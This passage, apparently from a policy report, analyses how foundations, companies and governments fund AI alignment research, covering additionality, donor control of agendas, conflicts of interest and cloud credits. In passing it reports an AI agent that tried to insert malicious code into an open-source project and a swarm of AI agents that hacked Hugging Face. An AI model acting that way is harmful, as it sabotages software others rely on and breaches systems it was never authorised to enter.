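If applied strictly, the rule could also exclude the strongest teams, because they have the best chance of finding money elsewhere. It treats the fund's money as a single sum, so applying it can't show whether a program with several funders needed all of them. The UK AI Security Institute's criteria for the Alignment Project didn't include the rule, and leaving it out probably did little harm.

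### Giving directly to one organisation

A donor can also avoid joint funds. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, the alignment nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving co-founded. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The base grant is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution.

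Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The NSF partnership took a year to produce a call for proposals, and researchers then had to apply and wait for a decision. Coefficient Giving could move faster partly because it had only one organisation to assess and didn't need a partner's agreement. The base grant includes a small budget for funding researchers outside Resolution, but Resolution hasn't announced an open call.

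Without government money, the additionality formula reduces to P − P₀. Coefficient Giving might have spent part of the $160 million on other alignment groups. Resolution expects the OpenAI Foundation, and donors who profit from Anthropic's stock market listing, to bring much more money into AI safety. One of these donors might have funded Resolution later, but Resolution's founders think that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that a delay would be harmful.

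Spending can also rise faster than research does. Resolution plans to pay well above the usual salaries at universities and nonprofits. When it hires someone who already worked on alignment, the field gains only the difference between that person's new work and their old work. This gain may be large if Resolution provides better colleagues and more computing power, but it is smaller than one would assume from the size of the grant. UK AISI has said that another Alignment Project round is unlikely in 2026, but neither its notice nor Resolution's announcement links this to the grant, so there is no good evidence that the grant affected AISI's plans.

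A direct grant gives the donor more control over what it pays for, while a joint fund may bring in more money for less relevant work. Suppose that Open Philanthropy could have spent its $5 million directly on projects that were all relevant to alignment. Suppose also that NSF's own spending would have had the same relevant share, r, with or without a partner. In millions of dollars, the partnership then produced more alignment research only if

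r × (20 − G₀) > 5.

For the partnership to be better than direct grants, r had to be above 25% if NSF would have spent nothing without it, and above 50% if NSF would have spent $10 million anyway. On the narrow count, r was 20%, so direct grants would have been better whatever NSF had planned. At 35%, the partnership was better as long as NSF would have spent less than about $5.7 million alone.

This calculation leaves out the respectability and new researchers that supporters of NSF funding hoped for in 2022. It also assumes that Open Philanthropy could have found $5 million worth of good projects, which Favaloro's comment gives some reason to doubt.

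A very large donor can also change what smaller gifts achieve. In the same month as the Resolution grant, Coefficient Giving gave GiveWell $1 billion, about as much as GiveWell expected to grant that year. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that both organisations had lowered their bar for funding. A smaller donor who supports a project just above the new bar may be paying for something the larger donor would have funded. If philanthropic money for alignment grows as Resolution expects, government funds will face the same problem, because more of their applicants will be able to get funding elsewhere.

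### How to measure it

The most useful evidence would be what rejected applicants did next. Andreoni, Payne and Smith compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful charities changed, using more than 5,000 applications made to Britain's National Lottery between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored each application before choosing the winners, and it sometimes passed over a charity in favour of one with a slightly lower score. A grant raised a charity's total income, so it didn't simply displace other funding, and the effect lasted well beyond the year of the award. Charities with incomes below £1 million showed the strongest signs of attracting further money.

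AISI could follow the 101 teams on its shortlist in the same way. Suppose that by 2028, 80% of the 60 funded teams had done the research they proposed, and 50% of the 41 rejected teams had done theirs with other money. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 30 of the 60 funded projects would have happened anyway, and the grants would be responsible for about 18 of the 48 completed projects. With so few teams, the uncertainty range would be about 7 to 29 projects. The rejected proposals were also presumably weaker. AISI could reduce this difference by comparing only teams with similar scores, but that would leave even fewer teams to compare.

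GiveWell has used a simpler version of this test. It looked at bed-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had paid for some of them. In 2018, it estimated that the next distribution on the foundation's list had about a 40% chance of going unfunded if the foundation didn't pay for it.

Coefficient Giving may be able to do the same for the NSF program. It had access to the proposals when it operated under its old name, so it could look up what the unsuccessful teams later published. Confidentiality would probably prevent it from naming the teams, but it could report the totals.

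Tracking rejected applicants would show whether the grants mattered, but not whether NSF needed the donor's $5 million to make them. The best evidence on the second question would be NSF's budget plans from before its talks with Open Philanthropy. Outsiders could also add up NSF's grants for similar research in other programs before, during and after Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If those grants fell by several million dollars a year when the program began, NSF was probably paying for much the same work under a new name.

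## How much say funders have over the research agenda

A donor that helps write the call for proposals or choose the winners can change what researchers study even if its gift adds nothing to total spending on alignment research, while one whose entire gift adds to that total may have no say over the projects. Funders' control rights differ widely among the five funds. In the table, "undisclosed" means that the fund has published no clear answer.

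| Fund | Who wrote the scope | Who sees proposals | Who scores them | Who decides | Who gets reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, after talks with the donors | NSF, its reviewers and the donors | Outside experts picked by NSF | NSF | NSF and the donors |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI | UK AISI, its reviewers and the other funders | UK AISI's researchers, then a separate panel; any funder may add its own scores | A board, drawing on these reviews | The Alignment Project team |
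| AI Safety Fund | Meridian issued the 2024 calls; the companies' part is undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| 2026 joint call | The partners, drawing on three of their own papers | All the partners | Undisclosed | The partners that pay for each project | Schmidt Sciences for its own grants; otherwise undisclosed |
| AI Forge | DARPA, NSF and US CAISI, with ideas from eight AI companies | Riverside Research and the Governing Council | Undisclosed | The Governing Council | The Governing Council sees a demonstration |

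Slides from an August 2026 talk by DARPA's program manager, published by SIGDIAL, show the companies' role in AI Forge a little more clearly than the program's website does. DARPA is lead and NSF is co-lead of the Governing Council, while AI companies appear as a Scientific Advisory Board, alongside a second advisory board for national security. Advisory boards usually make recommendations but don't vote. GovSignals' description of the selection steps doesn't mention the scientific board, so it is unclear whether the companies see the universities' abstracts before the council chooses among them.

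### Observing the review or taking part in it

The sharpest contrast is between NSF's program and the Alignment Project. Suppose a review panel gives a middling score to a proposal on the mathematics of deception, but one foundation thinks it is the best of the year. NSF would turn the team down, though the foundation could read the proposal and the anonymous reviews. In the Alignment Project, the foundation could score the proposal by its own criteria and perhaps pay for it.

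An unusual project can find a backer more easily when each funder scores proposals separately. If three funders each like 30% of the proposals and their tastes are unrelated, at least one of them will like about 66% of the proposals, while all three will like fewer than 3%. Real funders' tastes overlap, so the gap between these figures is smaller.

Funders have less power to stop a project than to support one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners can remove an application that fails their due diligence, but AISI's guidance doesn't mention a general veto. It also doesn't list the other funders' criteria, so a team could write its proposal around AISI's five published tests and still miss out on a foundation's money because of a criterion it had never seen.

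### Four routes of influence

Besides using its control rights, a funder can influence research by choosing the subject, helping to word the scope, picking the reviewers or the projects, and signalling to others that a field is respectable.

The evidence that funders shape the agenda is strongest for the choice of subject. NSF created a dedicated safety program only after a year of talks with a donor that wanted one. The partners in the joint call picked a subject that three of them had already published on. For AI Forge, the White House chose the subjects before any company came to the workshop. DARPA also hopes to influence research beyond its own grants. It wants to reduce the risk of working on these problems enough that AI companies will invest in them, which would "steer the broader AI community" towards abilities that matter for national security.

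It is harder to show that a funder influenced the wording. The joint call is the clearest case, because its organisers say which papers inspired it. NSF's program can be compared with the call that Open Philanthropy wrote by itself in 2025. That call's first research area was adversarial machine learning, which NSF had excluded. The second was sophisticated misbehaviour in large language models. Open Philanthropy said it wanted safety techniques for language-model agents of near-human ability and techniques that might still work on superintelligence. NSF's call did not emphasise either kind of technique.

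So Open Philanthropy either had limited influence over NSF's wording or changed its priorities in the two years between the calls. Both are plausible, given how much language models improved in that time. Open Philanthropy does seem to have been content with NSF's emphasis on guarantees, since its record of the grant gives the purpose as research into ways to "guarantee the safety of machine learning systems".

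Companies could also influence the Alignment Project's agenda by publishing lists of research problems. UK AISI wrote the fund's priorities, but it referred applicants who wanted more ideas to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Google DeepMind isn't one of the fund's backers, so a company can influence a public fund without contributing to it. Publishing a good list costs far less than a contribution, but it gives the company no formal rights.

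The best evidence that funders can choose projects comes from CIFAR, which picked four Canadian projects for its share of the Alignment Project. OpenAI has said that its money did not affect the selection. NSF's donors had no vote, and the joint call has not announced any awards.

Funders' influence through signalling is the hardest to assess. NSF put the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures below its own on the front of its call, and listed creating a research community among the program's aims. A computer scientist who considered AI safety a fringe concern might have taken it more seriously after seeing those names together. More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project and nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request for information, but they may have been drawn by the money rather than by respect for the subject. Better evidence of signalling would be researchers who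 took up the subject after a call and never won a grant.

### The host agency's taste

The people who run a call have their own opinions about good research, and they make many small decisions that donors never see. NSF's call lists four program officers, whose job includes choosing reviewers and recommending awards. Only one worked in Information and Intelligent Systems, the division that usually supports AI research at NSF. Two worked in the division that supports much of the agency's research on formal methods, and one in the division that supports cyber-physical systems. The program's investigators came mostly from formal methods, cyber-physical systems and control theory. The officers may have been assembling a team to suit the call, but they were also likely to know and trust reviewers from their own fields.

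AISI's taste is just as visible in its agenda, which is most detailed where its own staff and collaborators had been working.

Schmidt Sciences has backed three of the five funds, so comparing them is a rough test of whether hosts or donors matter more. The three supported very different research. The AI Safety Fund, hosted by Meridian and then the Frontier Model Forum, paid mostly for biosecurity and cybersecurity projects. The Alignment Project, hosted by AISI, leaned towards theory and drew in economists and physicists. When Schmidt Sciences ran a call itself, with partners, the subject was interacting agents, a topic from its earlier research agenda.

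This suggests that the host has more influence over the agenda than an ordinary contributor does. But Schmidt Sciences may have joined each fund because it liked the host's plans, in which case its own preferences still influenced the agenda. A donor that gives money to NSF can't choose the projects, but choosing an agency with well-known habits may be its most important decision about the agenda.

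### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

A funder with full control over a call's wording can still fail to change much research, because scientists decide whether to apply. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to measure how scientists respond to calls. NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own subjects, but it also issues targeted calls, each with roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours.

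Grant winners tend to be better scientists than losers, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Myers got around this by using the way NIH is organised. One group of reviewers judges applications from the same area of science, but the money comes from separate institutes for different diseases, as Myers explains in an online appendix. If the same reviewers place two applications at the 12% mark in the same year, an institute that can afford the top 15% of its applications will fund one, while an institute that can afford only the top 10% will reject the other, for reasons unrelated to quality.

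The targeted grants changed what scientists worked on. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that grant winners published more than comparable unsuccessful applicants and that their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then estimated the price of a change in direction from the money on offer in each call, how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched the call's aims, and who chose to apply. If scientists from distant fields apply only when the sums are large, those sums indicate how much money it takes to get them to move. Scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million to change the content of their work by 30%, where a one-in-four chance of a $2 million grant counts as $500,000. No common type of NIH grant is that large. Yet changes of 30% are common in the data, so scientists presumably also make them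 for other reasons, such as curiosity or a surprising result.

According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies usual funding of about $330,000 a year. NSF's safety grants were worth at most about $270,000 a year for a three-year Foundation project and $375,000 a year for a four-year Synergy project. By this standard they were ordinary research grants, far below four times the usual amount.

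The dollar figures probably don't apply to computer science. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, new animals and staff with different training, while a computer scientist may need only software and a few months of reading. But in any field where people spend years becoming specialists, a call should still mainly attract researchers already close to its subject, because they give up the least by applying.

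Myers found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost. NIH has nonetheless almost stopped publishing calls for proposals. A former NIH official reports in *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026) that the agency issued 756 funding announcements in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 in 2026 by mid-March.

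The application process also affects how large a grant funders must offer to draw researchers to a new topic. If the Alignment Project awarded its whole £27 million, the 800 or so applicants could expect an average of about £34,000 each, which is a weak incentive to abandon an established line of research. But the application had two stages, so an economist, for example, could put off most of the work of learning about alignment until AISI had shortlisted the idea. By then, the odds of funding were better than even and an adviser could help. This may be one reason the fund reached people outside the field without offering unusually large grants.

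### Did NSF's winners relabel their existing work?

The sceptics of 2022 expected established academics to relabel their existing work. Myers's results show why a broad call invites this. If the scope covers every system that contains machine learning, thousands of researchers can apply with almost no change of direction, and a sensible researcher will propose the smallest change that qualifies. A narrow scope rules out most of these applicants, but the funder must then choose between funding the few people already in the subject and paying much more to attract others.

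NSF tried to combine a broad scope with strict requirements. It rejected proposals that applied existing machine learning methods without addressing problems such as robustness, rare disasters or changing conditions. This probably kept out much ordinary machine learning, but it did nothing to discourage specialists in safe control or formal verification, who had worked on those problems for years.

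The awards fit this account, since more than half of the known projects are about autonomous machines, a familiar subject for those specialists. Even the Utah project, whose stated aims are closest to alignment research, may have needed little change of direction if its leader already worked on learning from human feedback.

The sceptics seem to have been right about who would win, but they may have been too pessimistic about what the winners would do. NIH's winners moved towards the aims of the call, even though it had mostly attracted people whose work was already close to those aims. Something similar may have happened at NSF. For example, the logic that the Nebraska and Augusta team designed is new work in an old field.

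NSF could settle this with Myers's method, by comparing the winning teams with those it narrowly rejected and measuring how close each team's papers were to the call's aims before and after the decision. With about 20 winners, the comparison would detect only a large effect. The first grants are just now ending. At NIH, the effect had disappeared four or five years after grants ended, so it would also be worth repeating the comparison then.

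Few people specialise in the subject of the joint call, interacting agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the organisers prefer proposals that study one area in depth to those that touch on several. With a maximum grant of $1 million, they probably can't pay established professors to move far from their current research. They may have more success with doctoral students and new postdoctoral researchers, who have less to give up.

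### The objection that donors have no mandate

Voters elect the politicians who set NSF's budget, but they have no such control over Open Philanthropy. Critics object that rich donors can use partnerships between the two kinds of funder to steer public science towards their own concerns.

In December 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was setting up a US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of US CAISI. Six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They supported NIST's work on trustworthy AI. But they were concerned that the new institute might fund outside organisations whose research was not open to scrutiny (Nextgov, *House lawmakers press for transparency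 in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, 2023).

Press coverage connected the letter to RAND, a large think tank that had received money from Open Philanthropy. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) quoted an unnamed AI policy professional who was surprised that RAND could take Open Philanthropy's money and then get government money for similar work. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that RAND had also advised on President Biden's executive order on AI, which led to the institute. If so, an organisation with a private backer helped shape a policy and then stood to gain a grant under it.

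A committee can reasonably ask about that, but an anonymous remark is weak evidence that the donor controlled anything. RAND might have given the same advice without Open Philanthropy's support. The lawmakers' demand was narrower than the critics' objection. They wanted NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards of merit and openness as other recipients of federal research money. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process.

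The NSF partnership does well by that standard because NSF held an open competition with outside reviewers and named its partners in the funding call. AI Forge arguably does worse, even though it involves no foundation. An elected government chose AI Forge's three original subjects, which gives it a better mandate than any of the other funds, but DARPA hasn't named the eight companies that helped choose the problems within those subjects. As of 2026, the objection about private influence on public AI research applies at least as well to companies as to foundations.

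### How good are the replies?

The scope of a joint fund is public, which helps guard against a hidden agenda. Anyone could read NSF's call, notice that it excluded research on attackers, and complain to NSF or to Congress. The call is less useful for tracing influence, because readers can't tell from the finished text which partner asked for a sentence or an exclusion.

Another defence is that the agency runs the review. NSF's rules kept the donors from rewarding their friends or punishing their critics. But donors can still influence the subject of a competition. If a donor persuades an agency to hold one on the safety of learning systems, every winner will work on the donor's subject, however carefully the agency picks them.

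How serious the concern about donor influence is depends on how much NSF would have spent on the subject without the gift. Donors hope their gifts will draw in public money, and critics worry about that same effect. A donor can't consistently claim that its gift brought in a great deal of public money but had little influence over public science.

The best reply to critics is that donors can draw attention to subjects that agencies neglect. NSF had no dedicated AI safety program before 2023, and its officials were free to decline the $5 million. They evidently came to think the subject deserved public money, and persuading officials of that is a normal part of politics. The drop in NIH's announcements strengthens this reply, because an agency that publishes fewer calls leaves more gaps for others to fill. But it also makes the critics' worry more pressing, since a donor's priorities count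 for more when the agency announces fewer of its own.

This reply is weaker for the joint call than for NSF's program. ARIA is a public agency, but a foundation manages the call, and one of the call's founding papers came from an AI company. The Cooperative AI Foundation does rule out lobbying and research that mainly advocates a specific policy or law. This keeps the partners from using grants to campaign for legislation they want, but it also excludes some questions the public might like researchers to answer.

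NSF, AISI and DARPA could easily answer much of the objection by publishing the comments that donors and companies make on a draft call. Outsiders could then check who wanted a subject left out, and an agency that had written its own scope could prove it. US regulators normally publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, so anyone can see what each company or pressure group asked for.

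## What company money and cloud credits change

Publishing the comments on draft calls would not reveal every kind of influence, because a company can influence an agency without asking for anything if officials avoid decisions that might annoy a company whose support they want to keep. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is especially exposed to this pressure because it tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, and both also back the Alignment Project, which AISI runs.

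### A tester with company backers

Suppose AISI finds a serious flaw in a new model while the model's developer is deciding whether to pay for more grants. AISI's staff could delay the report, describe the flaw more gently or put off a follow-up test. The developer wouldn't have to threaten anyone, and the staff might not notice that the money had affected their judgement.

The published safeguards, such as keeping research sponsors off the final panel, cover only the choice of grant winners, as does OpenAI's statement that its money doesn't influence the process. Neither covers how AISI tests OpenAI's models. AISI may keep its testers out of talks with donors, but the fund's published rules don't describe such a barrier.

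The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million a year, so OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 8% of one year's budget. OpenAI's money goes to outside researchers, so AISI's testers don't depend on it for their salaries. The staff who run the Alignment Project rely on it more, since OpenAI supplied about a fifth of their fund.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no donations from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* It has turned down donations to protect its impartiality and its reputation for being impartial. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, does accept money from large AI companies.

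UK AISI would still depend on the companies if it followed METR's example. It advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and a company could do more damage by withdrawing this access than by ending its grant funding. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the British government has also signed an agreement with OpenAI on security, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services. Returning OpenAI's £5.6 million would therefore remove only a small part of the conflict of interest.

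### The hope of another contribution

A simple calculation shows how money could matter without any say in selection. Let M be the amount a company might give next time, p the chance that it gives if AISI publishes nothing embarrassing about it, and q the chance that it gives after an embarrassing report. Publishing the report then costs the fund, on average,

(p − q) × M.

If M is £5.6 million, p is 60% and q is 30%, the expected cost is £1.68 million, or nearly four grants of £450,000. Both probabilities are invented. Keeping the company off the selection panel would not change M, p or q.

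The gap between p and q may be small in practice. A company that stopped giving just after a critical report would appear to be punishing the agency, which could harm the company's reputation more than the report did. AISI also considers a second round unlikely in 2026, which weakens the prospect of renewal. And AISI published its account of the agent that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, which no developer would have welcomed. That is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't know whether AISI has held anything back.

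Companies could reduce the problem by committing several years of funding at the start. A company that had already promised five annual payments could not use the next one as a reward, and AISI's staff would have less reason to worry about losing it.

Researchers who win grants face a milder version of the same pressure. Under the standard agreement published by DSIT, the department that funds AISI, either side can end a grant with 30 working days' notice, without giving a reason. A researcher who criticises one of the fund's backers therefore has to trust the department not to end the grant in response.

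The agreement also lets the department license the results to anyone, including for products sold anywhere in the world, as long as the purpose is to support other projects. The fund's company backers could therefore receive a licence, and so could their competitors. Projects paid for by other funders may have different terms.

### The precedent of NSF and Amazon

NSF faced a similar objection in 2019, when it opened its program on fairness in AI with Amazon. Each had committed up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The first call offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, each with a budget of $750,000 to $1.25 million.

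NSF kept Amazon further from the review than it later kept Open Philanthropy. Amazon could not observe the review or read any proposals. It received only totals, such as the number of proposals submitted and the number given each rating. NSF then gave Amazon the winners' names and budgets so that Amazon could pay its share.

Amazon had more influence once the research began. It made its own agreement with each winning team and could require reports, calls, meetings and site visits. Its researchers could advise a team that asked for help, and it could offer software and computing. NSF did not allow Amazon's staff to direct the research or require anyone to use what Amazon offered, and it told researchers not to give the company confidential information.

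The terms covering research results suited a company that builds products. Researchers had to release their code under permissive licences such as Apache. They could not normally use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Amazon could therefore improve the code and sell the result without publishing its changes. It also received a free licence to any inventions, which it could pass on to others. The public benefited too, because other companies could use the open-source code on the same terms.

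In *Nature* in May 2019, Yochai Benkler, who directed Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected to NSF's partnership with Amazon. He accepted that companies should contribute to the debate about AI, but wrote that they "cannot retain the power they have gained" to frame research on their own effects (Berkman Klein Center, *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). In the full article, reprinted by the Michael Dukakis Institute as *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI?*, he argued that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its peer review for a sum equal to 0.03% of the company's 2018 research and development spending, and that the partnership would weaken public research as a counterweight to company-funded research.

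Benkler knew that Amazon would have no vote, but he thought it still had "contractual, technical and organizational means" of promoting projects that suited it. The program's terms partly support him, since the agreements, computing and advisers closely match those three means. But Amazon could only promote projects that NSF had already chosen. AIwire (2019) reported that the safeguards had done little to reassure sceptics, who worried about several large technology companies' influence on fairness guidelines.

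The call's wording supports Benkler's argument more than the selection rules do. NSF and Amazon wanted AI systems that people would "readily" accept and expected the funded projects to broaden that acceptance. Each lead researcher was supposed to have computer science expertise, and each proposal needed a section on using the research in real systems. A sociologist who wanted to ask whether courts should use risk scores at all would have struggled to qualify. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* later explained that research framed around real systems would let technology companies apply the results quickly. NSF's computing staff might have written much the same call without Amazon, because they usually fund computer scientists and like the research to be useful.

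The awards don't look like product development for Amazon. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) describes second-round projects on hiring, medicine, education and criminal justice. Research on biased hiring software could embarrass any large employer that uses such software. The 13 projects in the last round included theoretical frameworks for algorithms and work to make speech recognition more accessible, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*. Speech recognition matters to Amazon, which sells voice assistants, but also to people whose speech the software fails to understand.

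### Whether the source of money changes the findings

The best evidence that sponsors affect findings comes from medicine. Conclusions favour the sponsor's product more often in trials sponsored by drug companies than in other trials. A company can produce this difference by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, measuring the outcome most likely to improve, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished, and fraud is rarely the cause.

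Alignment researchers could make similar choices, such as testing a safety method only against attacks it can stop, or studying a rival's model because permission to examine the sponsor's is harder to get. But a drug trial usually tests one product on one main outcome, while a theorem about deception may not clearly favor any company. The medical evidence therefore applies best to grants for evaluating models and worst to grants for theory.

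The joint funds are too new and too small to test well on their own whether company money affects what studies conclude. If 20% of independently funded studies and 10% of company-funded studies reached conclusions critical of a company's models, researchers would need roughly 200 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project has 60 projects, and for most of them AISI hasn't published which funder paid.

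NSF's older program has had more time to produce papers, but its records have a similar gap. The budgets on NSF's website cover only NSF's share of each project, according to its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. Outsiders can't use them to check whether projects that received more from Amazon produced results more favorable to the company. Researchers could start collecting that evidence if the funds published each backer's share of each grant.

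### What credits cost the company

Giving £100,000 in cash costs a company £100,000, but the cost of giving the same amount in cloud credits depends on how busy its data centres are.

Cloud prices vary with the chip, the region and the length of the booking, so this example assumes £4 an hour for one AI chip. At that price, £100,000 in credits buys 25,000 hours. If the chip and its cooling use one kilowatt and electricity costs 15p per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for those hours costs £3,750. A provider with idle chips might spend little more than that, but one with a queue of paying customers could lose nearly £100,000 in sales, or somewhat less if it would have given those customers discounts. By the same arithmetic, the £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services could cost Amazon anything from under £200,000 to the full amount if they are all used, and any unused credits would cost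 it nothing.

Cloud credits that cost the giver little are still worth the full price to a researcher who would otherwise have paid it. But their low cost to the giver is a reason not to add them to cash when comparing how much different funders have sacrificed.

### What £100,000 of credits can buy

Cloud credits are well suited to experiments that train many small models. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 83 hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

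| Price per chip-hour | Hours for £100,000 | Small models trained |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | 50,000 | 600 |
| £4 | 25,000 | 300 |
| £8 | 12,500 | 150 |

With 300 models, a team could compare two optimisers by training 150 with each, changing only the random starting point between runs. If the first optimiser produced a certain misbehaviour in 30% of models and the second in 15%, the team would very probably detect the difference. The Stanford project on optimisers would need this kind of experiment to show that a training method favours aligned models.

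The same £100,000 in credits would cover about 6% of a single training run for a large model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 408,000 chip-hours, which would cost £1.6 million at £4 an hour.

Researchers who study a model's internals can also use cloud credits if the model's weights are downloadable. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. The credits would keep that server running for 130 days.

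Credits for a company's own models instead let researchers run many tests on those models. If a test conversation uses 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost £2, £100,000 pays for 25 million conversations. If the model passed every test, its true failure rate would probably be below one in eight million, a far stronger result than the 10,000 tests discussed earlier could give. But the researchers could not examine the model's internals to find out why it behaved well, and they might be unable to repeat the experiment once the company withdrew that version.

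### Which research the credits favour

Cloud credits can't pay salaries. Suppose a theory project costs £200,000 in salaries, while an experiment costs £100,000 in salaries and £100,000 in computing. A fund with £1 million in cash can afford five projects of either kind. If a cloud company then adds £1 million in credits, the fund can afford ten experiments but still only five theory projects. An administrator who wants to announce as many grants as possible therefore has a reason to prefer experiments.

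Credits can also leave more money for theory. If the fund had already planned five experiments, the credits would cover their computing and free £500,000 in cash for theory. Whether credits shift a fund towards theory or experiments depends on the host agency's preferences. Theory is prominent in the Alignment Project despite Amazon's credits, so there is little sign that they shifted the project towards experiments.

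Credits may especially affect how researchers run experiments. A team with Amazon credits will store its data in Amazon's cloud and write its software for it, and moving them later takes time. Amazon also designs its own AI chips, which need different software from Nvidia's. A team with credits for one developer's models will naturally study those models, even if a rival's would suit the question better. The UK AI Security Institute reduced this problem by arranging computing with Amazon "and other providers" and by letting applicants ask for dedicated hardware when security required it.

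OpenAI considers companies best placed for research that needs leading models and a lot of computing power, and outsiders well suited to conceptual and theoretical work. This is a fair description of the present situation, but it deserves some scepticism as an account of who should do which research, since outsiders lack access to the leading models largely because companies don't give it to them. A company that wanted independent checks on its models could offer a few trusted teams supervised access to the models' internal workings. That might help those teams more than a larger grant, though it would also create a risk of leaks.

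### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Foundations might seem to offer a way around these conflicts, but a growing share of their money also comes from AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer, which is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, used an estimate that each holds about 1.8% of the company. Together the pledges would be worth

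7 × 1.8% × 80% ≈ 10%

of Anthropic's value. That was about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. By June, the valuation was $965 billion, according to Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. If the co-founders still held the same shares, their pledges had grown to more than $95 billion in four months.

*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually. Fortune (2026) cites a lower figure of roughly $300 billion flowing into philanthropy over several years. Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI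 safety, but 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, about 11 times the Alignment Project's whole budget.

Coefficient Giving, which co-funded NSF's program under its old name, is likely to handle some of this money. Most of the money it has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have also had a stake in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a weaker source than the press reports, values the stake at $500 million and says it was transferred to a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If that is right, the couple no longer profit personally from the stake, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still give them more to donate.

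There are also personal ties. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organization was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't think it had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others did.

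The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. It holds 26% of OpenAI, the company it is supposed to govern, and this stake makes up most of its assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A grant that led to costly restrictions on OpenAI's products could reduce the foundation's wealth.

Coefficient Giving gave the nonprofit Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025. The following July, after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Redwood could do this without relying on OpenAI for most of its income, and Berger doubts that such a group would exist without philanthropy. But if Anthropic's staff become major donors to Coefficient Giving, people with shares in Anthropic will help pay for investigations of OpenAI, its main competitor.

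Anthropic has tried to address part of the problem. In its February 2026 safety policy, it recommended that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims and required those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has pointed out that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit with no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from shareholders.

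Critics expect these donors to avoid funding groups that threaten their wealth. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused the grantmaker Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her claim is hard to verify, since a grantmaker could also reject a campaign because it disagrees with the goal or doubts the tactics. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that donors will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable. He would still be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff using their money to improve their own industry, which they know better than most donors do.

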